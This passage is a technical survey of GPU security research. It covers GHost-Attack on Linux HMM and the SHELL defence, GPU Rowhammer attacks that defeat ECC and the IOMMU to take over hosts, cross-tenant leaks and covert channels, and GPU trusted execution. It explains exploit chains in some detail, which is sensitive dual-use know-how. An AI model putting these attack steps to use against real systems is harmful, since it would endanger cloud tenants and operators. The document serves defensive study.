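The driver requirement excludes some computers that otherwise qualify, because HMM does not work with NVIDIA's closed-source kernel driver (Phoronix, *NVIDIA CUDA 12.2 Released With Linux HMM Support*). That may be why a user with a recent Linux kernel and an Ampere card found HMM off (forum post, *Issue Activating HMM Feature on NVIDIA RTX A4500 with CUDA Toolkit 12.4*). Such cases should become rarer, because NVIDIA planned to replace the closed driver with the open one.

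Operators can check a computer with NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` tool, which reports "HMM" as the addressing mode when the feature is active. Checking the program's source code is not enough, because even a program that copies all its data by hand is exposed. The driver serves any valid address the GPU kernel tries to use.

### How a GPU kernel learns the host's layout

Roh and colleagues' GHost-Attack begins with an attacker who already controls a GPU kernel, either through a memory bug or by supplying the code. The attacker must then find something worth changing in the host process, whose memory layout Linux has randomised.

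An attacker doesn't need to guess addresses when the host process uses the CUDA runtime. The runtime always places a region for communication with the GPU at the same address in the process, and that region contains a pointer into the host's heap. Elsewhere in the heap, the runtime keeps a table of where each part of the process begins and ends, including its code, data, stack and libraries. With HMM on, a GPU kernel can follow the pointer, find the table and read it.

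Extra random bits would not help, because the table contains the addresses that Linux chose for every part of the process. The attack differs from the leaks in CUDA's own ASLR, which reveal addresses on the GPU.

NVIDIA could randomise the position of the communication region, but Roh and colleagues consider this insufficient because programs designed for HMM pass host addresses to their GPU kernels as ordinary arguments. Randomisation would make the attack harder, since one such pointer reveals less than the complete table, but an attacker could still start a search from that pointer.

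### Why canaries and W^X give little protection

Once the attacker knows the layout, the GPU kernel can write directly to the data that controls the host program. Roh and colleagues did this in two ways.

The first changes a return address on the host's stack. A host program often waits for its GPU kernel to finish, and the waiting function's return address stays on the stack the whole time. The GPU kernel overwrites only that address and leaves the canary intact. The GPU kernel can also read the host's stack, so the canary can't be kept secret from it.

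The second way is to overwrite a function pointer in the table that the CUDA runtime uses to call functions in other libraries. Linux can make such a table read-only after filling it in, but NVIDIA built its library with a weaker setting that leaves the table writable. The stronger setting should block this attack, but not the first one.

The host's W^X does not stop either attack, because the altered pointer or return address leads to code that is already on the host and that the CPU may execute. But the GPU's lack of W^X makes the earlier stage easier, because the attack code can arrive as part of an input.

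A hardware shadow stack on the host should detect the changed return address, but it does not protect function pointers. Roh and colleagues report no test against a shadow stack. A test would also need to check whether HMM lets a GPU kernel write to the shadow stack's special pages, because the rule against ordinary writes to them was designed for CPU instructions.

Processes remain separated, because HMM gives a GPU kernel access only to the memory of the process that launched it. But by running code on the host, the attacker can now do things that were impossible on the GPU, such as asking the operating system to open files or start programs, reading data that the program never sent to the GPU, including other users' requests, and continuing to run after the GPU kernel has ended. The IOMMU doesn't prevent the attack when the driver itself moves the pages, and GPUBreach bypasses it in a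 different way, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

### A planted bug in PyTorch

Roh and colleagues tested the attack on an RTX 4060 with driver version 570, CUDA 12.8 and Linux 6.8. Their first target was PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. They assumed a company used it to answer requests from the public and the attacker was a customer.

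They also assumed that PyTorch contained a suitable bug, and added one themselves. Their GPU kernel copied a request's identifier into a 16-byte array without checking its length, then called a function pointer stored nearby. A long identifier changed the pointer so that it led to machine code hidden in the attacker's input. That code read the host's layout, replaced a function pointer in the CUDA runtime and made the host run a command of the attacker's choice.

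CUDA's canaries would not have prevented this. The array is smaller than the 40-byte threshold that Roels and colleagues found, and the GPU kernel uses the altered pointer before it returns, which is when the canary would be checked.

However, the bug may be easier to exploit than a typical one in released software, because the researchers' published example uses a compiler option for debugging GPU code that also turns off most optimisation. With optimisation on, the compiler might have replaced the pointer with a direct call, leaving no pointer in memory to overwrite. The attacker must also know where the GPU will store the input, which CUDA's ASLR makes somewhat harder.

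Roh and colleagues describe their bug as similar to a known PyTorch vulnerability, but the source they cite is Di and colleagues' general study of GPU overflows. They also cite a 2025 report of an illegal memory access in a PyTorch function, which is evidence that PyTorch has memory errors but not that an attacker could use this one to hijack a GPU kernel. Their experiment, like Guo and colleagues' attacks on neural networks, doesn't show how often a suitable bug occurs.

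### A future interface in Chrome

In the second demonstration, Roh and colleagues ran their own GPU kernel instead of exploiting a bug in one. Web pages can already run code on a visitor's GPU through the WebGPU interface, but it does not accept CUDA code. The researchers assumed that a future interface would, and imitated one by building their kernel into Chrome 138 so that it ran when the browser opened a particular page.

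The GPU kernel read the layout of Chrome's GPU process, which runs in a sandbox that restricts its use of the operating system. It then redirected a function pointer so that the process sent device drivers requests chosen by the attacker. The sandbox has to allow such requests because the process needs them to work normally. An attacker could use them to exploit a flaw in the GPU driver and gain control of the whole computer, but the researchers did not demonstrate that step.

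No web page can carry out GHost-Attack on today's Chrome. The attack is a more immediate danger to a cloud service that accepts GPU kernels from customers and runs them inside its own host process. A customer who rents a GPU and supplies both the CPU and GPU code gains little from the attack, because they already control the host process.

### How SHELL separates shared data from the rest

A GPU kernel needs only a small part of the host's memory. SHELL, the defence that Roh and colleagues built, tries to identify that part and blocks access to the rest. It consists of modified versions of the Clang compiler and NVIDIA's open-source driver.

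The compiler looks for every place where the host launches a GPU kernel and traces the pointers passed at launch back to where the program allocated the memory. It then adds code that reports these memory areas to the driver, which keeps them in a table. The table's entries come only from the host's code, so a hijacked GPU kernel cannot add to them.

When the GPU faults on a host address, the driver looks it up in the table. If the address belongs to shared data, the driver moves the page as usual. Otherwise it rejects the access, even though the page exists.

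This check is too coarse to work alone, because the driver handles GPU faults in blocks of 64 KB, or 65,536 bytes. If a program shares a 100-byte array, the other 65,436 bytes in its block become accessible too, and they might include a password or a function pointer. SHELL therefore gives shared data its own blocks:

| Where the program keeps the shared data | What SHELL does with it |
|---|---|
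| Global variables | Moves them to a separate region |
| Heap | Reserves them from a separate pool |
| Stack | Moves them to the separate heap pool and frees them when the function ends |

SHELL stopped both demonstrations from reading the host's layout or changing its pointers. It does not stop an attacker from hijacking the GPU kernel and using it to corrupt neural network weights on the GPU or falsify results. The driver also keeps one table for the whole process, so a hijacked GPU kernel could probably reach data the host had shared with another kernel. The host must still treat anything in shared memory as untrusted. If a program shares an object that contains function pointers, for instance, the GPU kernel can change them without breaking SHELL's rules.

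### What SHELL costs, and what developers must do

Roh and colleagues measured the overhead with a program from NVIDIA that uses HMM to process climate data. They ran each test 100 times and took the average:

| What they measured | Without SHELL | With SHELL | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole program | 3.109 seconds | 3.140 seconds | About 1% |
| Reserving a region directly from the operating system | 5.5 microseconds | 6.1 microseconds | About 11% |
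| Handling one GPU page fault | 97 microseconds | 109 microseconds | About 12% |

The program used the same amount of GPU memory in both cases. It reserved a region directly only three times, compared with 1,440 ordinary heap allocations, so the slower reservations had little effect. Page faults could matter more in other programs. At roughly 12 microseconds extra per fault, 100,000 faults would add 1.2 seconds if the driver handled them one after another. Both versions used jemalloc, the memory allocator that SHELL depends on, so the comparison doesn't include any effect of switching to it. One program is a narrow basis for judging the overhead, though the researchers had few to choose from because HMM was still new.

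Developers do not have to change their GPU kernels, but they must recompile the host program with the modified compiler. They may also have to mark shared regions that the program reserves directly from the operating system, as the researchers did in the climate program. Operators must install the modified driver.

Third-party libraries are likely to be a bigger difficulty. HMM is attractive partly because a GPU kernel can use data from a library that was not written for GPUs. If nobody has recompiled that library with SHELL, its data will not be in the driver's table, and the GPU kernel will fail when it accesses that data. Linked data structures pose a similar problem. A program might pass a GPU kernel the first item of a list in which each item points to the next, and the compiler would have to recognise that every item needs sharing. A correct program stops working if the compiler misses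 an item, while sharing too much exposes host data again.

Turning HMM off is simpler, and NVIDIA's driver has a setting for it, `uvm_disable_hmm=1`. NVIDIA documents the setting as a workaround for an unrelated problem with MIG, its system for partitioning GPUs. Programs that copy their data or use Unified Memory should continue to work, but those written for HMM need changes. Turning HMM off is the obvious choice for a service that handles input from strangers and does not use HMM.

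Another option is to launch risky GPU kernels from a separate, sandboxed process. Roh and colleagues object that an attacker could still take over that process, as they showed in a Chrome test. Sandboxing would still limit the damage if the process held only one customer's data.

### NVIDIA's response

The researchers identified the attack on 17 April 2025 and reported it to NVIDIA on 2 June. Their report described the problem and included a working attack and a prototype of SHELL. Their paper, which appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, mentions no reply, and NVIDIA does not seem to have commented publicly on GHost-Attack.

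NVIDIA has credited two of the researchers, Sihyun Roh and Byoungyoung Lee, with finding a flaw in its driver, CVE-2026-24190. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190 (GCVE-0-2026-24190)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates the announcement to 26 May 2026. The flaw let a user gain improper access to GPU resources, and its possible consequences included code execution. For NVIDIA's GeForce cards, the entry lists driver versions 580.159.03 and 595.71.05 as fixed.

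This was probably a different problem. The entry does not mention HMM, and the flaw affects Windows as well as Linux, whereas GHost-Attack depends on a Linux feature. *Reversing NVIDIA’s CVE-2026-24190*, by the security company LevelBlue, compares the Windows driver before and after the update and attributes the flaw to missing checks on requests from ordinary programs. But that comparison could not have revealed a change to HMM on Linux, so it does not completely rule out a connection.

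Operators should therefore not assume that the May 2026 update stops GHost-Attack. Researchers could check newer releases by testing whether the communication region still has a fixed address and whether a GPU kernel can still read host data that the program never shared. Randomising the address alone would not fully fix the problem.

### AMD GPUs and Grace Hopper

AMD planned to add HMM support to ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, according to Roh and colleagues. If kernels on AMD GPUs can also reach all of a host process's memory, they could in principle attack the process in the same way. But an attacker could not use NVIDIA's runtime to find host addresses and would need another source, such as the pointers that a program passes to its GPU kernels. The researchers tested only NVIDIA hardware. They note that some drivers may copy host pages to the GPU instead of moving them, so SHELL's driver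 component might need a different design for those drivers.

The problem probably also exists on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, which combines an Arm CPU and a GPU. NVIDIA disables HMM on this system because the hardware provides the same kind of sharing. The GPU uses the host's page tables through a feature called ATS, so a GPU kernel can reach memory that the program did not explicitly share. Nobody appears to have published a version of GHost-Attack for Grace Hopper, and an attacker would have to reuse different host code on an Arm CPU.

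Turning HMM off gives no protection on Grace Hopper, where it is already off. SHELL would not work there unchanged either, because its check runs when the GPU faults on a host page, and a GPU that can look up the page in the host's page table may never raise that fault.

On such hardware, NVIDIA also offers a mode called CDMM, in which the operating system no longer manages the GPU's memory. Starting with driver 580.65.06, it is the default on systems that use NVIDIA's GPU Operator software on Kubernetes. CDMM restricts how the operating system uses GPU memory, not what a GPU kernel can do to host memory. Blocking GHost-Attack on these systems would probably require a second page table for the GPU that lists only the pages the program means to share.

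## Do page tables, partitions and the IOMMU contain a hostile GPU program?

These barriers stop ordinary out-of-bounds accesses from reaching other tenants, but they can fail against a program written to attack them. In April 2026, researchers showed that an unprivileged program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 could take over the host with the IOMMU on. It flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, then exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver. By August, members of the same group had repeated this with error-correcting memory also on. The cards known to be vulnerable are workstation models, though some cloud companies rent them out. No comparable attack on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 or H100 appears to have been published.

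### What each layer divides

The driver gives each process that uses the GPU its own page table. Suppose programs A and B both use address 5,000, which A's table maps to physical page 70 and B's table maps to page 91. Nothing in A's table maps to page 91, so A cannot reach B's data, whatever address it calculates. A cannot edit its own table either, because none of its addresses map to the memory that holds the table. But the driver stores the tables in the same device memory chips as every program's data.

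Under time-slicing, the GPU runs one program briefly and then switches to another. The waiting programs' data can stay in device memory. Cloud operators can also share a GPU between containers with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which runs the programs at the same time.

MIG lets an operator split the hardware of an A100 into up to seven instances, each with its own multiprocessors, cache and memory channels. The vGPU software, under which Guo and colleagues found that ASLR had no effect, gives each virtual machine a fixed share of device memory. The virtual machines either take turns on the multiprocessors or each get a MIG instance.

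| Layer | What it divides | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Page tables | Addresses | Memory chips, caches, multiprocessors and the driver |
| Time-slicing | Time on the multiprocessors | Memory chips and the driver, and on-chip memory in turn |
| MIG | Multiprocessors, cache and memory channels | Some address-translation hardware, the link to the host and the driver |
| vGPU | Device memory, plus either time or MIG instances | The Virtual GPU Manager on the host, and whatever time-slicing or MIG leaves shared |

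### The IOMMU, and how an attack got past it

A GPU page-table entry can also point to host memory, which lets a GPU kernel work directly on a host buffer. According to *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017), the driver checks permission in software when it sets up the mapping, and the CPU does not check again when the GPU uses it.

The IOMMU checks every access in hardware as it translates the GPU's address into a physical address in host memory. It caches recent translations to save time. The hardware does not update this cache when the translation table changes, so software has to clear old entries.

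If the operating system withdraws the GPU's permission to use a page of host memory and gives that page to a program that handles passwords, the GPU can still read it until software clears the old address translation. Zhu and colleagues exploited this weakness to bypass the IOMMU even in its strict mode, which experts had considered the most secure.

Researchers built two attacks that gave GPU code access to host memory. In one, they altered NVIDIA's driver while it was running so that it mapped sensitive host memory for an unprivileged GPU program. In the other, they replaced the code on a small management processor inside the GPU. The attacker needed to load code into the operating-system kernel for a short time, and so already controlled the host. The attacks helped the attacker avoid detection, since most security tools do not inspect code on a GPU.

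The IOMMU could have stopped such access if software had managed its cache safely. It also has to be enabled, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes it as disabled by default in BIOS settings. Even when enabled, it allows access to any memory the driver maps, including the host pages that GHost-Attack uses.

### Data left behind by the last program

Page tables do not cover a GPU's registers or on-chip memory. If nothing clears these between programs, the next program can read what the last one left.

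*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that a program on Apple, AMD and Qualcomm GPUs could read data that another program had left in local memory, which CUDA calls shared memory. NVIDIA's GPUs did not leak in these tests. The attack used a GPU kernel that copied the contents of local memory while another user's chatbot was running. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, it recovered about 5.5 MB each time the chatbot launched a GPU kernel, or about 181 MB for one answer from a model with seven billion parameters. That was enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. Clearing local memory before another program starts would stop the attack.

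Older NVIDIA cards had a narrower leak, through registers. PixelVault, a proposed system for storing encryption keys on a GPU, kept its master key in registers and relied on the key disappearing when its GPU kernel ended. Zhu and colleagues used a modified debugger to recover register contents after a GPU kernel had ended. This worked only while another GPU kernel from the same process was still running, but an attacker could arrange that under PixelVault's design.

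### A shared cache under MIG

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found that MIG instances shared the last level of the cache where a GPU, like the IOMMU, keeps recent address translations. NVIDIA had presented MIG as a complete division of the GPU's memory system.

Two programs in different instances can use the shared cache of address translations to send each other messages. The sender signals a 1 by using many pages, which pushes the receiver's translations out of the cache, and a 0 by doing nothing. The receiver times its own memory accesses, which are slower if its translations are gone. Zhang and colleagues sent up to 31,000 bits per second this way on a commercial cloud service, with about 99.8% accuracy.

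At that speed, a 256-bit encryption key takes less than a hundredth of a second to send, while a gigabyte of model weights takes about three days. The sender must already have access to the secret, for instance as a malicious library inside the victim's program. The channel therefore lets two partitions communicate when they are not allowed to, but it does not let one tenant read another's memory at will.

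### Bit flips in GPU memory

A Rowhammer attack changes memory without writing to it. DRAM holds each bit as an electrical charge. Repeatedly reading one row drains charge from nearby rows, and a bit flips if too much leaks away before the next refresh. The attacker reads only its own memory, so the page tables permit every access.

*GPUHammer* used Rowhammer to produce eight bit flips across four memory banks on one RTX A6000. It had to overcome three obstacles in GPU memory. Reads take about four times as long as on a CPU, the chips refresh their rows more often, and they detect heavily used rows and refresh the neighbours early. The attack read from many threads at once, which raised the rate to about five times that of a single thread, and added reads of decoy rows to evade detection.

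Flipping one well-chosen bit reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%. Many neural networks store weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with five bits for the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight multiplies it by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277.

Four more attacks followed in 2026. The table gives the number of flips in each memory bank of an A6000 with error correction off, and the strongest defences that each attack overcame:

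| Attack | Flips per bank | What the attacker gained | IOMMU | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2 | Damage to another user's model | Not relevant | Off |
| GeForge | 2.2 | Control of the host | Off | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 129 | Control of the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | Control of the host | On | Off |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Control of the host | On | On |

GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor come from the University of Toronto. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues independently tested 25 Ampere and Ada GPUs and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable, which is evidence that the problem is not confined to one faulty card. They report an average of 129 bit flips per bank, but the GPUThor paper gives their average as 94.8. GeForge, by a third team that includes Guo, also gained control of a host through the GPU's page tables.

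### From a flipped bit to the whole GPU

A page-table entry is a number stored in memory, so a bit flip can change which page an address maps to. For example, if program A's address 5,000 maps to page 70 (1000110 in binary) and the bit worth 8 flips, the address then maps to page 78 (1001110).

If page 78 holds part of A's page table, A can rewrite that table with ordinary instructions. It can add an entry for page 91 and read B's data, or read all of the GPU's memory in the same way. The GPU's memory management unit still works correctly, but it uses a table that the attacker controls to translate addresses.

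The attacker first has to get page tables placed next to memory rows they can hammer. NVIDIA's driver normally keeps the tables in a region far from users' data, but *GPUBreach* found that once this region is full, the driver puts new tables among users' data. The attacker can tell when this has happened because a nearly full GPU responds more slowly while it moves data to the host.

With control of the table, the researchers stole secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers, while another process was using it. They also copied a language model's weights. Both programs shared only the GPU with the attacker, through time-slicing.

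### From the GPU to the host

Each page-table entry has a field that indicates whether the page is in device or host memory. Changing that field gives the attacker a way to access host memory. With the IOMMU off, GDDRHammer used this method to read and write all of the host's memory.

With the IOMMU on, a GPU can reach only the host buffers that the driver has set aside for it. *GPUBreach* attacked the driver through those buffers. A management processor on the GPU writes messages to one of them, and each message includes its length. The driver used that length to copy the message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fitted. The attacker wrote a false length, so the copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote pointers that the driver used later. This let the attacker change kernel data and become root.

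The last step was an ordinary buffer overflow in C code on the CPU. A stack canary would not have caught it, because the attack changed pointers beside the buffer and didn't need to change a return address. The IOMMU correctly allowed the GPU to write to that buffer, because the driver had given it permission.

The attack works only if error correction is off and the attacker can learn the layout of the operating-system kernel's memory, which the researchers assumed was possible through known side channels. It also needs Unified Memory, which some vGPU configurations disable, including those that time-slice one GPU between several virtual machines. The driver bugs limit the attack less, since they could be exploited in driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and on two other GPUs where the researchers simulated the bit flip.

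### Why error correction was not enough

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising customers to switch on error-correcting memory, or ECC. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into their memory chips use it automatically. On workstation cards, it reduces speed by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of memory. The Toronto group found two cloud providers that rented out vulnerable GPU models with ECC off.

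The GPU appears to store one byte of error-correcting code (ECC) for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere, in which case the GPU changes the wrong bit and continues with corrupted data. ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they produced so few flips that two almost never fell in the same 16 bytes.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more bit flips. GPUs merge repeated requests for the same data, which had weakened earlier attempts to concentrate on one row, so the researchers found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that the chip's detector acted about once every 72 refresh intervals, where earlier attacks had assumed it acted at every one, so they could read the important rows more often and spend less time on decoys. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor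 breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, this cut the time for a complete takeover from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. That comparison must be with error correction (ECC) off, since GPUHammer's method cannot defeat ECC.

Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of four cards with ECC off, and counted all the flips:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
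| RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 |

ECC could have corrected nearly all of these flips, because most were the only one in their 16-byte block. But across all four cards, 387 blocks had two flips and 2 blocks had three, which ECC cannot correct. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both blocks with three.

With ECC on, the tested A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stops every program on the card and requires a reset. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud GPUs found, an attacker could keep the GPU out of service for nearly a quarter of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took 18 hours, the card was flagged as defective and became eligible for a free replacement, which a dishonest owner could exploit.

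The attackers also took over the host. After the GPU detects a double flip, it keeps using the damaged page-table entry for the roughly 10 milliseconds it needs to shut down. With the IOMMU off, the attackers can change the host's memory and become root in less than one millisecond, but with it on, 10 milliseconds is too short for the attack through the driver.

A triple bit flip that ECC miscorrects does not trigger a shutdown, so the attacker has enough time to complete the driver attack. The researchers found one such error on their A6000 and used it to become root with both defences on. They needed four days to find a suitable error and less than two minutes to gain control of the GPU's memory. They assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card, so they demonstrated an unprivileged user taking over a machine. Other tenants would make the memory layout harder to predict.

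The evidence that an attack can defeat ECC and the IOMMU together is therefore a single error on one card. With ECC enabled, the paper shows a takeover only on the A6000, although The Next Web reports one on all four GPU models. The other three were rented from a provider that did not let customers enable ECC.

### Which GPUs are at risk, and what NVIDIA advises

Lin and colleagues also tested other cards through cloud providers and found no bit flips. The cards included the Ampere-generation A10, several Ada workstation cards, the L4 and L40, the RTX 4090, and the A30, which uses the stacked memory common in data centres. The chips may be less vulnerable, or they may have a different detector that nobody has yet learned to evade. NVIDIA's 2025 notice lists Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell as generations that Rowhammer might affect.

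NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, summarises it:

- Switch on both ECC and the IOMMU.
- Use data-centre cards where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors and unexpected resets.
- Review how users share GPUs.

NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The A6000 results support only the weaker claim, that it limits the takeover. With ECC on, 26 double flips and one triple flip found on that card were suitable for an attack, and enabling the IOMMU would have left the attacker with only the triple flip.

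Error monitoring is also only a partial defence. A sudden rise in corrected errors should reveal an attack while the attacker is still searching for useful bit flips, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The mechanism that retires damaged rows also does not react to three flipped bits that error correction has miscorrected.

MIG might help, because separate memory channels should keep one tenant's hammering away from another tenant's rows. However, an attacker would target its own page table, which should be in its own partition. A corrupted entry might then give access to memory outside that partition, depending on checks that NVIDIA has not described. *GPUBreach* lists the attack's effect under MIG as unknown.

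On any card with this flaw, the driver could protect page tables by always storing them well away from users' data, so that an attacker had no neighbouring rows to hammer. Hardware could also attach a message authentication code to each entry, much as WarpGuard does with return addresses. The code would then no longer match an altered entry, however many bits had flipped. Memory chips that count how often each row is activated could prevent the flips altogether, but cards already in use would not benefit.

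### Why the driver is the common weak point

All these layers rely on NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the host with kernel privileges. It fills in the GPU's page tables, arranges which host buffers the GPU may use, and switches between programs. Under vGPU, each virtual machine has its own copy of the driver, but the Virtual GPU Manager on the host serves them all.

The driver also takes input from unprivileged programs, which ask it to reserve memory or launch GPU kernels. Any user of the GPU can try to exploit a mistake in how the driver handles these requests, without needing Rowhammer. CVE-2026-24190, which LevelBlue traced to missing checks, was one such mistake. NVIDIA's October 2025 driver bulletin included CVE-2025-23280, in which the Linux driver could use memory after freeing it, which might let an attacker run code or gain privileges.

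The driver's other source of input is the GPU, against which it had hardly any defence. *GPUBreach* found dozens of places where the driver used values from the GPU, including sizes and array indexes, without checking them. Some of these places had checks in debug builds, but NVIDIA's compiler settings removed them from the released driver. NVIDIA seems to have assumed that only trusted parts of the GPU could write to the buffers holding these values.

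A driver update could fix this part of the problem without new hardware. The driver could copy each message into memory that the GPU cannot reach, then check it there before using it. Without the copy, a hostile GPU could change a value between the check and its use. The update would close the known route past the IOMMU, but it would not prevent the bit flips or protect other tenants' data on the GPU.

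The Toronto researchers told NVIDIA about GPUBreach on 11 November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Tenants who do not want to trust the driver at all can use confidential computing, which treats the host's software as potentially hostile.

### Guardian: a fence made of software

Some systems put several tenants' GPU kernels under one page table so that the kernels can run at the same time and leave less of the GPU idle. A stray pointer in one tenant's code can then reach another's data. MIG would prevent this, but its partitions have fixed sizes, and a tenant may leave much of its share unused.

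Guardian, a research system by Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024), divides the shared addresses into one range per tenant and adds a check to every memory access. It works with unmodified programs by intercepting each tenant's calls to CUDA, including requests to copy data, and inserting the checks into each GPU kernel's PTX before the kernel runs.

A check can force an address into the right range instead of rejecting it. Suppose a tenant has 1,024 bytes starting at address 4,096, and its code tries to write to 5,500. The check keeps only the low 10 bits of the address, which equal 380, and adds them to 4,096, so the write goes to 4,476. It may damage the tenant's own data, but it cannot reach anyone else's. The check takes two quick operations on the address and needs no table of buffers.

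Guardian slowed machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and Caffe by 4% to 12%, or 9% on average. That is less than CuSafe's 13%, but Guardian checks only which tenant an address belongs to, so it doesn't detect an overflow from one buffer into another owned by the same tenant.

The fence also works only if the GPU runs the code that Guardian has modified. Guardian modifies PTX, so it can't add the fence to libraries that contain only SASS. Because NVIDIA's GPUs lack W^X, a hostile tenant could also write a kernel that overflows its own stack and returns into machine code hidden in its data, where Guardian would have added no checks. Hardware page tables would still confine that code, but all tenants share the same page tables under Guardian, so the code could reach other tenants' memory.

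## Can trusted execution be extended from the CPU to accelerators?

Trusted execution can be extended to accelerators, and NVIDIA has sold GPUs that support it since the Hopper generation. With a trusted execution environment (TEE) on both the CPU and the GPU, a tenant no longer has to trust the cloud operator's software. On recent hardware with careful configuration, this protection slows language-model inference by about 1% to 3%. But in 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to forge the evidence that such a system is genuine. A TEE also does not stop hostile input from exploiting a buggy GPU kernel.

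### Why a CPU enclave is not enough

On a CPU, Intel's SGX protects part of a program in a TEE called an enclave. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. In each case, the CPU encrypts the protected memory.

This protection ends when the program sends work to an ordinary GPU. Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018), in *Graviton*, give the example of a program that multiplies two matrices. Even if the program runs in an enclave, an attacker who controls the host can recover both matrices and the result, in several ways:

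- The driver writes the GPU's page tables, so a hostile driver can give another program access to the matrices.
- The data and launch commands travel over PCIe, the bus between the CPU and the GPU, where an attacker with physical access can read or change them.
- The host can read the GPU's memory directly, through addresses that the GPU provides for managing it.

The enclave could encrypt the matrices first, but the GPU has to decrypt them to multiply them. The GPU therefore needs a key that the host does not know and a way to prevent the host from accessing the decrypted data.

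### Where the research designs place trust

Graviton puts the protection in the GPU's command processor, which receives the host's commands. The driver still requests memory but can no longer edit the page tables. If the driver tries to give one program a page that belongs to another program's protected data, the command processor finds the page in its ownership records and blocks the request. Volos and colleagues left the GPU's cores and memory management unit unchanged. They also trusted the GPU's memory, because data-centre GPUs have it in the same package as the processor, where the connections are very hard to tap.

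*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, which changes the host without modifying the GPU. HIX moves the critical parts of the driver into an SGX enclave, and only that enclave may send commands to the GPU. Modified host hardware locks the PCIe routing and the addresses that lead to the GPU, so the operating system cannot redirect those commands. The same approach could protect other accelerators on the bus. But with an unmodified GPU, HIX cannot stop someone from tapping the bus or the GPU's memory.

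Encryption hides the content of GPU commands but not their timing. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) trained a model on how long an image classifier's GPU kernels took to run. Using only these times, the model could tell which of two classes an image belonged to with 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell with more classes but stayed above chance.

Telekine hides this pattern by sending commands at a fixed rate and data in fixed-size pieces. When there is no work to send, it sends empty launches, so a busy job looks the same as an idle one. The application runs on the user's computer, and only the GPU work goes to the cloud. Telekine needs a GPU with a TEE like Graviton's, and assumes that other tenants cannot spy on the work through shared GPU hardware.

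*Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) removes the host from the trusted system altogether. It modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU). The model and data arrive encrypted, and the NPU cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It encrypts the results before restoring access. The host still prepares the list of tasks and could add one that copies the model's weights out, so the NPU checks the task list and the compiled code before starting work.

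| Design | What the user trusts besides the accelerator | What has to change | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | A CPU enclave, or the user's own computer | The GPU's command processor and PCIe controller | 17% to 33% |
| HIX | The CPU and the enclave that contains the driver | The CPU and the PCIe hardware | 26% on average |
| Telekine | The user's own computer | Software, plus a GPU that has a TEE | 10% to 22% for training |
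| Ascend-CC | Nothing on the host | The NPU's firmware, driver and software | Under 1% for inference |

These figures come from different workloads, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The Graviton and HIX tests also had to emulate the designs' new hardware, while Ascend-CC ran on a real card.

### How NVIDIA's version works

NVIDIA combines two of these ideas. The driver runs in a confidential VM on the CPU, and the GPU guards its own memory. NVIDIA publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the system by recording how the driver communicated with an H100, a Hopper GPU. It starts up as follows:

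1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, its security processors accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive separate keys from it for each kind of traffic.
4. The GPU signs an attestation report containing hashes of its firmware and settings. A program in the VM checks the certificates and compares the hashes with reference values from NVIDIA.
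5. If everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to accept work.

The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, and the host cannot read the GPU's protected memory. The VM and GPU therefore exchange data through a buffer that both can access. To load a neural network, the VM encrypts a block of weights and puts it in the buffer. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into protected memory. Each message uses a new counter value, so the check also rejects an old block that an attacker sends again.

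A firewall blocks most of the host's other routes into the GPU. Gu and colleagues read all 16 MB of the H100's control registers from the host. With the protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of those locations do.

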